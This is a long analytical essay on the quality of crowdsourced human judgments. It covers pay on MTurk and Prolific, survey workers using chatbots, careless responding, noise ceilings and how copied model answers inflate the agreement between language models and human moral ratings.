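Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour, whereas MTurk has never had a minimum. Some researchers pay exactly the minimum. For example, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports paying £6.00 an hour, with a £1 bonus in some versions of the experiment. But the minimum covers only time spent in studies, so a worker paid $8 an hour who spends a quarter of each hour looking for the next study earns $6 an hour overall.

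The minimum hourly rate doesn't remove the reward for speed either. Researchers convert it into a fixed payment per submission, so a worker who finishes in a third of the expected time triples their hourly pay.

### Whether higher pay buys better answers

Paying workers more does not necessarily make them more careful. In two MTurk experiments that Mason and Watts reported in 2009, better-paid workers completed more tasks, but not to a higher standard. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, because workers who received more money also thought the work was worth more, and so the extra pay did not motivate them. The payment scheme did affect quality, with a quota system producing better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, likewise found that the payment method changed both quality and time spent when total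 pay was about the same.

Ho and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra pay improved workers' performance. They offered 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers learned after accepting the task that they would receive another $1 whatever they did. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who were offered nothing extra. Offering the $1 only to those who found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found had the same effect, and it cost $0.97 per worker in total instead of $1.50.

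Ho and colleagues also tested the effect of fear of rejection by telling some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their pay. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee. The others apparently worked harder because they did not know how many mistakes they had to find to be paid. This could explain why the unconditional bonus helped, since a worker with $1.50 at stake has more reason to avoid rejection than one with 50 cents at stake.

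A second experiment is evidence against another possible explanation, gratitude for a surprise bonus. Workers had to spot differences between pictures, and those who knew from the start that they would get $1.50 did about as well as those who expected 50 cents and then learned of an extra dollar. Both groups did better than workers who got only 50 cents.

The size of a bonus matters up to a point. In the proofreading task, a possible bonus of 5 cents had little effect, while larger ones helped. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that bonus size alone affected neither quality nor effort, but changing it between two consecutive tasks affected both. Ho and colleagues point out that the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base pay, so it may already have been enough to get people's best work.

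Bonuses can improve work only on tasks where trying harder improves the result. When Ho and colleagues had 400 workers transcribe speech in heavy accents, bonuses made no difference, even though average accuracy without a bonus was only 75%. Workers who spent longer were no more accurate, which suggests that the workers were already doing as well as they could.

Effort helps people read a moral scenario, because a careful reader notices the one or two words that change its meaning. But their judgment of the scenario has no correct answer that a researcher could reward. *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters* reports that MTurk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating what other workers would answer. That scheme is useful for labelling facts, but it would work badly in a survey of values because it would pay people to hide unusual opinions and report what they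 think is the majority view, which a chatbot could help them guess.

Good pay also doesn't make up for a bad pool of workers. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour on both Prolific and MTurk, and Douglas and colleagues also paid the same on both. Both teams got far worse data from MTurk. The platforms differ in too many ways for these results to show that pay has no effect, but a researcher would be unwise to rely on pay alone.

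### Why people turn to a language model

When ChatGPT was new, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* suggested that workers might use language models to get more done and so earn more. But the workers Xu and Malkin suspected of using one were not faster than the others. Xu and Malkin compare them to software developers who overestimate how much time AI saves. The suspected users may also have been doing something else during the task. In Hara and colleagues' logs, 61% of workers had held two or more tasks at once, so a long completion time does not always mean a lot of work.

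Others may want to save effort or be unable to say what they mean. Zulkey reports that Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific users, whose most common reason for using a language model was needing help to express their thoughts. Many also said they used one when the instructions seemed unclear. Xu thinks people stop paying full attention when a survey confuses them or gives them too much to take in.

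Schirra, Volkov and Bentley (2025) interviewed 17 people who take part in online research. The paper's title quotes one of them describing a chatbot as a way "to polish your own thoughts". According to Xu and Malkin's summary, the participants used chatbots to polish their answers, not to create them. People may describe their own behaviour generously in an interview, and 17 interviews are too few to show how common each kind of use is. Sehgal and colleagues examined chat histories and found that some workers go further and have ChatGPT supply part of the answer.

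Writing in a second language gives workers another reason to use a language model. A worker may understand a question about duty or loyalty but struggle to write three sentences about it in English. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* lists translation among the ordinary uses of a model. Some of these workers are eligible and only need help with English. Others have falsely claimed to live in the United States, and fluent text also helps them hide this.

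Tedium probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) asked crowdworkers about a "digital twin", a language model that would answer routine questions on their behalf. Of the workers, 48.9% were interested in using one, 28.4% were unsure and 22.8% thought they were unlikely to use one. They were frustrated with repetitive work but wanted to handle meaningful tasks themselves, and one doubted that a model could "truly represent me". They would use this tool openly, so their interest in it is weak evidence about covert use.

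Xu and Malkin expected people to use language models more in a longer survey, but they flagged one of 50 people in the ten-minute version and four of 50 in the five-minute version. That difference could easily be chance, and ten minutes is not very long. In Sehgal and colleagues' much larger dataset, workers used ChatGPT more often on longer tasks.

Fear of rejection may have a similar effect on people who write badly. It made workers try harder in Ho and colleagues' 2015 experiment, but at that time effort was the main way to produce better work. Now a worker who fears that a researcher will reject a short or clumsy answer can have a chatbot lengthen and correct it. This is an inference from the older experiment, and it may apply to only a few workers, since rejection is rare.

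Many people who never use a language model on surveys give moral reasons, which the income model leaves out. In Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey, they tended to mention authenticity and the validity of the research, and some regarded using AI as cheating.

### The workers' side

*Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (Fowler, Jiao and Pitts, 2022) analysed almost 1,400 written comments about what annoyed workers on the platform. Some of the problems came from MTurk, but researchers could have fixed many of the others.

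Returned tasks are a likely example. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may have given up on these tasks because the instructions were poor or the page was too broken to submit, though the logs do not show the reason. In either case, workers are not paid for their time, and the requester loses nothing. Researchers who underestimate how long a survey takes also pay a lower hourly rate than they promised, and the rate is lowest for the workers who read most carefully.

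Wrongful rejection is harder to measure. Hara and colleagues cite earlier research in which many workers said they had not been paid for adequate work, and they note that platforms rarely let workers dispute a rejection. In their data, requesters rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome was known. But the outcome was known for fewer than a third of tasks, and workers may have returned some of the others because they feared rejection. Workers can therefore face a lot of anxiety and unpaid work even when the recorded rejection rate is low.

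The rules on AI are often unclear as well. Sehgal and colleagues did not count polishing an answer as AI assistance, but Xu and Malkin did, because a researcher cannot tell an edited answer from a generated one. When Xu and Malkin asked one group not to use AI, they named the writing assistant Grammarly alongside ChatGPT. A worker who has used such a program for years to correct their grammar could break one researcher's rule without noticing, even though another researcher would allow it.

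People can also learn to lie from the way researchers screen them. Data & Society's *Chatbots in Disguise* describes interviews in 2025 with people who claimed to use chatbots for their mental health. They gave fluent but vague answers, and some did not seem to be in the United States. After about 25 minutes with one man, the interviewers told him he would be paid either way and asked him to be honest. He admitted he hardly used chatbots for that purpose. He said people like him read the recruitment notice, have ChatGPT play the kind of participant the researchers want, and rehearse its answers, sometimes reading them aloud from the screen.

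The researchers call these "survival strategies" because such interviews pay much more than ordinary gig work. The pay explains the lying, but the answers are still unusable. Guaranteed payment led to honesty in this interview but to less effort in Ho and colleagues' experiment. Someone who is sure of being paid has less reason to invent an answer, but also less reason to work hard on a real one.

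## How careless answers create disagreement that people do not have

Careless answers end up in the same dataset as considered ones, and published percentages describe the mixture of the two:

recorded answers = (1 − c) × true answers + c × careless answers

Here c is the careless share of the sample, and the true answers are those of the attentive people. Estimates of c vary widely, but 10% is a reasonable example. If careless people click at random on a yes/no question, half of them say yes. Two questions then come out like this:

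- 95% of attentive people agree: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5% recorded.
- 1% of attentive people agree: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9% recorded.

On the first question, the share of apparent dissenters nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%. On the second, a view that almost nobody holds appears to have the support of a small minority, but about 85% of those apparent supporters clicked at random.

People who say yes to everything usually do more damage:

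| Attentive people who say yes | Recorded with random answers | Recorded with yes-saying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95.5% |

Random answers pull every result towards 50%, while yes-saying pulls it towards 100%. Yes-saying therefore causes the larger error unless more than 75% of attentive people say yes. A bigger sample doesn't reduce either error, because the careless share stays the same. *How much carelessness is too much?* (Welz, Archimbaud and Alfons, 2024) derives formulas for this kind of bias on rating scales, where earlier work had relied on simulations.

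On a scale from −4 to +4, random clickers average 0, so if 10% of respondents click at random, every average moves a tenth of the way to zero. For example, people rated closing the elevator door on a neighbour −2.36 on average, while GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.47. If 10% of those people had clicked at random, the attentive average would be −2.62, about a quarter of the way to GPT-4o-mini's rating. The standard deviation among attentive people would be 1.45, compared with the recorded 1.78, so random clicking would account for about a third of the variance. The true share was probably lower than 10%, because Schröder and colleagues had already removed people who failed an attention check.

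### Bleach and nuclear submarines

In June 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published an online survey about how people were protecting themselves from COVID-19. About 4% of respondents reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach, and about 4% reported doing so with soapy water, as did about 4% with household cleaner. Taken at face value, these answers imply that millions of Americans did these things.

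Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, using the same questions and sample provider, and again got 4% for each practice. But they also added checks, including a word-matching task and questions such as whether the person had ever suffered a fatal heart attack. In the first sample of 600 people, 5.8% said they had had one, and 11.9% claimed to know the meaning of "wuttlet", an invented word.

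Of the 140 people who failed at least one check, 37.9% reported swallowing or gargling one of the three products, compared with 1.3% of the other 460. Those who failed were also less likely to report cleaning their homes more often, a common behaviour. The mixture formula predicts this pattern, in which rare behaviour is overstated and common behaviour is understated. But if all 140 had clicked at random, 87.5% would have said yes to at least one of the three questions, so many people who fail a check evidently answer other questions sensibly.

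In the second sample, of 688 people, 55 reported one of these practices, and 43 of those had failed a check. The researchers asked the other 12 whether they had meant their answer, and nine did not confirm it. Two more said it had been unintentional. The last claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih".

Litman and colleagues conclude that all the reports came from problematic respondents. That conclusion depends on the second sample, where people who did not confirm their answers counted as problematic. In the first sample, about six people passed every check and still reported the behaviour, and nobody asked them about it. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch. Even so, the follow-up questions make the 4% figure very hard to defend.

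The problem can be worse within a subgroup. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment with an opt-in sample, which people join through advertisements or websites instead of being selected at random. Among adults under 30, 12% said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. So did 24% of people who identified as Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else. Since hardly anyone has such a licence, at least 12% of the under-30 group must have answered falsely. If they were choosing between yes and no at random, about as many others would have chosen no, so about 24% of the group would have been answering at random.

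In December 2023, another opt-in poll found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew repeated the question in January with a panel that it recruits by mail from randomly selected addresses, and 3% agreed. The share of young adults who opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances was also lower in Pew's panel, at 23% compared with 48% in the opt-in poll.

Both results are harder to explain with a single kind of carelessness. If the Holocaust item were a yes/no question and the true figure were 3%, random clickers would need to make up 36% of the young adults to produce the 20%. But that share of random clickers would raise opposition to abortion only from 23% to about 33%, not to 48%. Pew thinks that many respondents were falsely claiming to be young, perhaps to get past screening questions. These respondents may also have given their real opinions, which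 were those of another generation or another country.

### The highest score a perfect model could get

If a benchmark scores models by total variation distance, careless answers lower the score of even a model that reproduces the attentive answers exactly. Suppose every attentive person gives an act the same rating on the nine-point scale. If 10% of raters click at random, 8.9% of the recorded ratings fall on other points, so a perfect model has an agreement score of 0.91, however many raters there are.

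Random clicking shrinks all the item means by the same proportion, and yes-saying shifts them all in the same direction. Neither change by itself affects the correlation of item means, but careless answers also make each mean less precise, which lowers the correlation.

The maximum follows from a short derivation. Let X be an item's recorded average. Split it into T, the average that an unlimited number of similar respondents would give, and E, the sampling error, which is unrelated to T. The reliability of the human data is the share of the variance in X that comes from T:

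reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

A model that predicted T perfectly would have this correlation with the recorded averages:

r = Cov(T, T + E) / (SD(T) × SD(X)) = Var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(X)) = SD(T) / SD(X) = √reliability

SD is the standard deviation, and the covariance reduces to Var(T) because E is unrelated to T. If the reliability is 0.81, no model can be expected to correlate above 0.90 with the human averages.

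To estimate reliability, researchers split the raters into two random halves, average each item's ratings within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. This correlation, r, reflects only half the raters, so they use the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), to estimate the reliability of the full sample. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which compares a model with people's ratings of how safe the places in images seem, the halves correlated at only 0.356. That gives a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling of a little over 0.7 on a model's correlation with the ratings. The model's actual correlation was 0.262, so noisy ratings explain only part of its poor score.

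A single rating in that study had a reliability of 0.138, from which one can calculate the ceiling for other numbers of raters:

| Raters per item | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

How much carelessness lowers the ceiling depends on the number of raters too. Suppose the attentive averages for a set of moral items have a standard deviation of 1 around zero, and attentive people's ratings of each item have a standard deviation of 1.5. If careless people click at random on the scale from −4 to +4, the ceilings are as follows:

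| Careless share | 10 raters per item | 100 raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.96 |

With 100 raters, even bad contamination barely limits the correlation, so a high correlation with a large sample is not evidence that the raters were attentive.

A model can correlate with a human sample more strongly than two human samples correlate with each other, because both human samples contain sampling error and the model's prediction does not contain that error. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that differences between ideological groups correlated at 0.35 across questions between two random halves of the human sample, and at 0.47 between one model and a half-sample. A perfect prediction could have reached about √0.35 = 0.59, so the agreement between the two halves was not the ceiling for the model.

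Model answers can also be noisy, for example if they vary between runs. In that case, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses √(human reliability × model reliability) as the ceiling. If both reliabilities are 0.90, the ceiling is 0.90, compared with about 0.95 when only the human answers are noisy.

Noise can also make people look more varied than they are. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), the noise ceiling averaged .90, so about a fifth of the recorded variance between societies was sampling error. A model that reproduced the real differences exactly would have seemed to understate them. The researchers corrected for this by using only the variation that appeared in both halves of each society's sample. This removes chance error but not a bias common to both halves,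 such as a constant share of people who say yes regardless of the question.

### Correlations that carelessness creates

*Insufficient Effort Responding* (Huang, Liu and Bowling, 2015) showed with a personality questionnaire, a simulation and a sample of employees that careless answers can create correlations between people's answers to different questions. Researchers had long assumed that careless answers could only weaken such correlations.

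Careless people's scores tend to gather around the middle of a scale. If attentive people score near the bottom on two unrelated scales, careless people score higher than they do on both, and the two scales appear to be related. Suppose attentive people average 1.5 on each of two scales from 1 to 5, careless people average 3, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.5. With a careless share of 10%:

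- The difference between the groups adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.2025 to the covariance, which would otherwise be zero.
- The variance of each scale rises from 0.25 to 0.4525.
- The correlation is 0.2025 / 0.4525 = 0.45.

If attentive people averaged 4.5 on one of the scales, the correlation would be −0.45. It would be zero if they averaged 3 on either scale, because careless people would have the same average on that scale.

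Careless answers are especially likely to create false correlations between rare opinions. If 1% of attentive people hold each of two unrelated views, and 10% of the sample is again careless, the views will correlate at 0.39 when careless people click at random and at 0.91 when they say yes to everything. In Litman and colleagues' second sample, dangerous cleaning practices explained 14.7% of the variance in reported health symptoms among problematic respondents, but almost none among the others.

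In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) tested this with 386 people from MTurk and Prolific. Participants filled in psychiatric questionnaires and then played a game in which they had to learn which of three options paid out most often. On the questionnaires, 22% endorsed at least one impossible or very improbable statement. Excluding these people reduced the share of the sample that met the threshold for hypomania, a state of abnormally raised mood, from 13.0% to 4.0%, close to the estimated 5% in the general population.

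In the full sample, people with more symptoms of depression or anxiety appeared to learn differently. Most of these correlations disappeared when the researchers excluded people who had answered the questionnaires carelessly. The correlations mostly remained when the researchers instead removed the same number of people at random, so the smaller sample was not the reason. Excluding people who had done no better than chance in the game hardly helped, because many of the careless respondents had played it well enough to stay in the sample.

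Collecting more data made false positives more common, unless the share of participants who answered carelessly was very low. A larger sample reduces the random error around the false correlation, which makes it more likely to be statistically significant. *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* (Sarna, Dar and Mazor, 2026) reports a similar problem in large online studies of confidence and psychiatric traits.

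Carelessness still weakens correlations in other datasets. In *More than just noise*, 11.3% of the 1,112 Turkish students failed an instruction to choose "Neutral", and excluding them slightly raised the main scale's correlations with related scales. That scale had six reversed items, which tend to pull a careless person's total towards the middle.

False correlations matter for value research when a benchmark tests whether a model reproduces the structure of human opinion, and not only the average. Answers to questions about serious wrongdoing are usually lopsided. Someone who clicks at random may appear to approve of theft, cruelty and fraud, and enough such people will look like a small group with a consistently amoral outlook. A model that correctly shows no sign of this group would then score lower on the benchmark.

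### How much moral disagreement could be noise

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, a benchmark built around disagreement. It contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The human reference is 51,776 judgments by other users, an average of 32 per dilemma. These users were unpaid volunteers, so they had no financial reason to rush, but nobody screened them for attention.

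The researchers had each model judge a dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the shares of model and human verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable. Pooling several models' answers gave the closest match, with an average difference of 0.22. Models did well where at least 90% of people agreed. In the most evenly divided dilemmas, the difference rose to about 0.3 for the pooled models and 0.34 for OpenAI's, which often gave the same verdict on nearly every run. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

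Careless, random answers explain very little of this disagreement. They pull the results towards an even split, so they distort them more when people mostly agree. If 10% of users had answered at random, a recorded majority of 90% would mean a true majority of 94.4%, while a recorded majority of 55% would mean a true majority of 55.6%. 90% of a unanimous community would have to answer at random to make it look divided 55 to 45.

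Sampling error matters more. Two sets of 32 answers will differ by about 0.10 on average by chance if the population is evenly divided, and by about 0.04 if 95% of it agrees. Even a perfect model would therefore appear to do worse on divided dilemmas, though a difference of 0.3 is far too large to be due to chance alone.

Misreading is a more plausible source of false disagreement than random clicking. If a third of readers mistake who started a quarrel, a dilemma on which everyone would otherwise agree splits 67 to 33. The models also read different texts from the people, because Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the dilemmas to reduce flattery of the narrator and the use of memorised posts. In a comprehension test, 86 to 92% of people who read the rewritten versions chose the answer most common among readers of the originals. That is good agreement on the main facts, but a verdict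 can depend on a detail that the rewriting left out.

A researcher who can contact the same people again can separate noise from opinion by repeating the question. People with settled views will mostly repeat their answer, while people who click at random will do so half the time on a yes/no question. If a share c of respondents click at random and everyone else repeats their answer, the repeat rate is 1 − c/2, so a repeat rate of 90% implies that 20% are clicking at random. Some attentive people do change their minds, so this is an upper estimate. Repeating the question also won't catch people who misread the text the same way twice, so the survey needs a question about the facts too.

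Another test uses items on which almost everyone should agree, such as whether it is fine to torture a dog for fun. If 4% say yes, at most about 8% are clicking at random. The researcher can use that figure in the mixture formula to calculate how divided the attentive people are on the real items. Neither test is possible with the Reddit data, but users had to give reasons, and a relevant reason on each side is good evidence that a disagreement is real.

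Russo and colleagues also reduced the difference on the most divided dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05 by giving models sets of values sampled from people's reasons. Making a model's answers more random would reduce the difference there too, so this result is not evidence that the human disagreement is real. The 0.05 is lower than the 0.10 that chance should produce with 32 independent answers on each side, so it needs checking.

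### When wrong labels made models look worse

Bad human answers have lowered models' scores on factual benchmarks as well. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets in which people had labelled whether one text was factually consistent with another. They had four language models relabel a sample of 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the examples on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label.

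In each sample, 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong. In one case, a source text called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent with it. Correcting the labels raised measured performance by up to 15%.

Some of that increase comes from the method. The researchers checked only the examples on which the models and the labels disagreed, so a correction could turn a model's mistake into a success but never the reverse. Examples that the models and the original labellers both got wrong were still counted as correct. The study used models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which are now several generations old, but the mislabelled benchmarks would understate a better model's accuracy even more, since a perfect model can score only 79% if 21% of the labels are wrong.

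An expert can correct a factual label by reading the source text, but nobody can correct a moral rating that way. A researcher who replaces an unusual moral rating with the majority's may be deleting an honest opinion.

### Statistical models of rater reliability

When many people label the same items, researchers can estimate who is reliable without knowing any of the correct answers. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. For each rater, it estimates how often they give each label when a particular label is correct. For each item, it estimates how likely each label is to be the correct one. The calculation goes back and forth between the two:

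1. Take the majority label on each item as a first guess at the correct one.
2. Estimate every rater's error rates by comparing their labels with these guesses.
3. Recalculate the correct labels, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a simpler version from 2013. It assumes that a rater either gives the correct label or "spams", choosing labels by a personal habit such as always clicking the first option. Each rater's competence score is the estimated probability that they are not spamming. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) explains that MACE keeps all raters but gives more weight to competent ones. Other researchers have used the scores to exclude raters.

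These methods assume that every item has one correct label. That is reasonable for factual questions, but on moral questions it can lead them to count dissent as error. Suppose ten people carefully judge 40 acts as wrong or fine. They all agree on 20 acts and split seven to three on the other 20, with the same three people in the minority each time. The majority calls half of the acts in each set wrong. The methods will treat the majority's verdicts as correct, so the three dissenters will match the "correct" label on half of the 40 acts.

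Under MACE, a rater who picks between the two labels at random when spamming matches the correct one with probability θ + (1 − θ) / 2, where θ is the competence score. The three dissenters match it 50% of the time, so they get θ = 0, the same score as someone who always clicks at random, even though they read every word.

If the researcher removes the dissenters, the recorded split on the contested acts changes from 70:30 to 100:0. The agreement score on these acts for a language model that always gives the majority verdict rises from 0.7 to 1. Publishing only the estimated correct label has the same result, even if the researcher keeps the dissenters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), which tests several methods of ranking raters and removing the lowest, warns that such filtering distorts the distribution of labels.

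The three dissenters agree with each other on all 40 acts, while random clickers agree on about half. MACE doesn't use this difference, but researchers could check for it before removing anyone with a low score. Agreement alone doesn't prove sincerity, however, because yes-sayers also agree with each other, and so do people who share answers in a click farm.

*NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a model that lets each subgroup have its own correct label while still estimating which individuals are spamming. If the three dissenters belonged to one religious group, the model could keep their shared verdict as that group's view. But people often disagree within a group, and a lone dissenter would still look unreliable. The method also depends on knowing who belongs to which group, and self-reported membership can be false. In Pew's opt-in sample, about a quarter of the people who identified as Hispanic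 also claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

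## How model-written answers inflate agreement between models and people

Careless answers usually lower a model's agreement score, while answers that workers copy from a language model usually raise it.

### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose that a share λ of the answers in the human reference comes from the very model under test. This share is the contamination rate. For one answer option, let h be the share of people who would choose it on their own and m the share of the model's answers that fall on it. The dataset then records

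recorded share = (1 − λ)h + λm

and the model differs from the recorded share by

m − (1 − λ)h − λm = (1 − λ)(m − h)

Every difference shrinks by the same factor, so the total variation distance, which is half the sum of their absolute values, shrinks by that factor too:

measured distance = (1 − λ) × true distance

A true distance of 0.30 becomes 0.21 when λ is 30% and 0.297 when λ is 1%. The 30% figure is close to the 2023 estimates for summarising tasks, and Sehgal and colleagues observed the 1% figure across all kinds of study on Prolific. A researcher who knew λ could recover the true distance by dividing the measured one by 1 − λ.

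Some benchmarks use other distances. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the answer scale the model's answers would have to move to match people's. The same rule holds for the Wasserstein distance, but it is only approximate for the Jensen–Shannon distance, which *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses. In one question from that paper, 41.2% of Americans considered a strong economy more important than a good democracy, and the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. If 30% of the Americans had copied the model, the total variation distance would have fallen by 30%, but the Jensen–Shannon distance by only about 21%.

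For the correlation of item means, assume that the human and model averages each have a variance of 1 across items and a true correlation of r. The recorded average for an item is (1 − λ) times the human average plus λ times the model's.

- Its covariance with the model's average is (1 − λ)r + λ.
- Its variance is (1 − λ)² + λ² + 2λ(1 − λ)r.

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives

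measured correlation = ((1 − λ)r + λ) / √((1 − λ)² + λ² + 2λ(1 − λ)r)

| True correlation | λ = 1% | λ = 10% | λ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A correlation that is already 0.95 has hardly any room to rise. Copying does most harm where the model and people really disagree.

Model-written answers inflate agreement even more if the model's ratings are more extreme than people's, as they often are. On the 30 altered scenarios from Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's average ratings were about 2.7 times as spread out as people's, and the two sets of averages correlated at .53. If 1% of the raters had submitted GPT-4o-mini's ratings, the correlation would have risen to .55. With 10% it would have been about .70, and with 30% about .90. Copied answers most easily distort results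 on items like these, which the researchers wrote to expose differences between models and people.

### Less tidy kinds of copying

The formulas make three assumptions, none of which is likely to be exactly true: that workers copy the same model the researcher tests, that they copy equally often on every item, and that everyone else answers attentively.

**A different model.** If workers copy another model, the measured distance is at most

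(1 − λ) × distance from the tested model to people + λ × distance between the two models

If the true distance between people and the tested model is 0.30, the distance between that model and the one workers copied is 0.10, and the share of copied answers (λ) is 30%, then the measured distance is at most 0.24. Measured agreement is still inflated, though less than if workers had copied the tested model itself.

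Models tend to resemble each other on moral questions. On the altered scenarios, the four models that Schröder and colleagues tested correlated with each other at .71 to .92, but with people at .46 to .64. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five newer models' verdicts on 100 scenarios and found a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

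Models may be growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) examined which sentences models and people highlight in web documents. On its measure of agreement, two models from 2024 scored 0.056 and two from 2026 scored 0.178. Highlighting differs from moral judgment, but if the same trend holds there, which chatbot a worker uses will matter less and less.

Copying can also change which model looks best, because it favours the model that workers use most. On the altered scenarios, Llama 3.1 correlated with people at .64 and GPT-4o-mini at .53. If 10% of raters had copied GPT-4o-mini, Llama's correlation would have risen to about .74 and GPT-4o-mini's to .70. If more than about 17% had copied it, GPT-4o-mini would have overtaken Llama.

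A worker might ask a chatbot to answer as someone of their age, country or politics would, which can change the answer a lot. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond. About 31% of actual Russians chose that answer.

Suppose 10% of the Russian respondents had copied this model:

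- If they copied its default answer, the recorded share would be 28.0%. The gap between people and the model's default answer would shrink from 30.2 to 27.2 percentage points.
- If they asked it to answer as a Russian, the recorded share would be 35.3% and the gap would grow to 34.5 points.

In the second case, the copied answers make the default model's answers look less like people's than they are. But if the researcher also asks the model to answer as a Russian, the original rule applies again, and the gap shrinks by 10%, from 42.9 to 38.6 points.

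The answers models give in character still depend heavily on which model is used. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used real survey records to create simulated members of a panel on a Korean nuclear plant. The share of simulated members in favour of resuming the project ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% in the real panel. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models playing security experts were each more consistent with themselves than with the real experts.

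Models can also caricature the groups they imitate. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5, playing members of different groups, overstated partisan and racial hostility about sevenfold. If 5% of the people in each group submitted such answers, the recorded hostility would be 1.3 times the true level (0.95 + 0.05 × 7).

Workers may judge easy cases themselves and ask a chatbot about the difficult ones. For example, 20 easy items with a true distance of 0.05 and 20 contested items with a true distance of 0.35 average 0.20. If workers copy 5% of the answers on every item, the average falls to 0.19. If they copy the same number of answers but only on the contested items, it falls to 0.1825, nearly twice as large a drop. This would particularly affect findings like that of Russo and colleagues, that models matched people worst on the dilemmas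 that divided people most.

Random clicking can hide the effect of copying answers from a model. Suppose 70% of attentive people call an act wrong and the model always does, so the true distance between them is 0.30. If 10% of the sample clicks at random and 6.7% copies the model, the two errors cancel, and the recorded share is still 70%. A researcher who then uses attention checks to remove the random clickers, but not the copiers, will record 72% and a distance of 0.28, which is less accurate than the result before screening.

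**Majority labels.** Many datasets publish only the answer that most raters gave. Suppose 40% of people would apply a label to a text and the model also applies it. With five raters, a majority will apply it 32% of the time. If 30% of raters copy the model, each rater's chance of applying the label rises from 40% to 58%, and the chance that a majority applies it rises more, from 32% to 65%. If 1% of raters copy the model, the majority's chance rises only to 33%.

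### An experiment with visible suggestions

The closest direct evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, in which Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) openly showed workers a model's answers and measured the effect on the model's score. They recruited 410 people through Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts about COVID-19 in New York and 20 possible labels, including "Family & Friends" as a motive for vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

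One group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a line of text, as a line of text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1. The researchers then scored each model's labels against each group's.

They used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that people also gave, and recall is the share of people's labels that the model also gave. F1 is

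2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model applies a label to ten excerpts and people apply it to eight, with five excerpts in common, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.625 and F1 is 0.56.

| Human labels used as the truth | GPT-4 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Made without suggestions | .47 | .44 |
| Made with the same model's suggestions as text | .79 | .79 |

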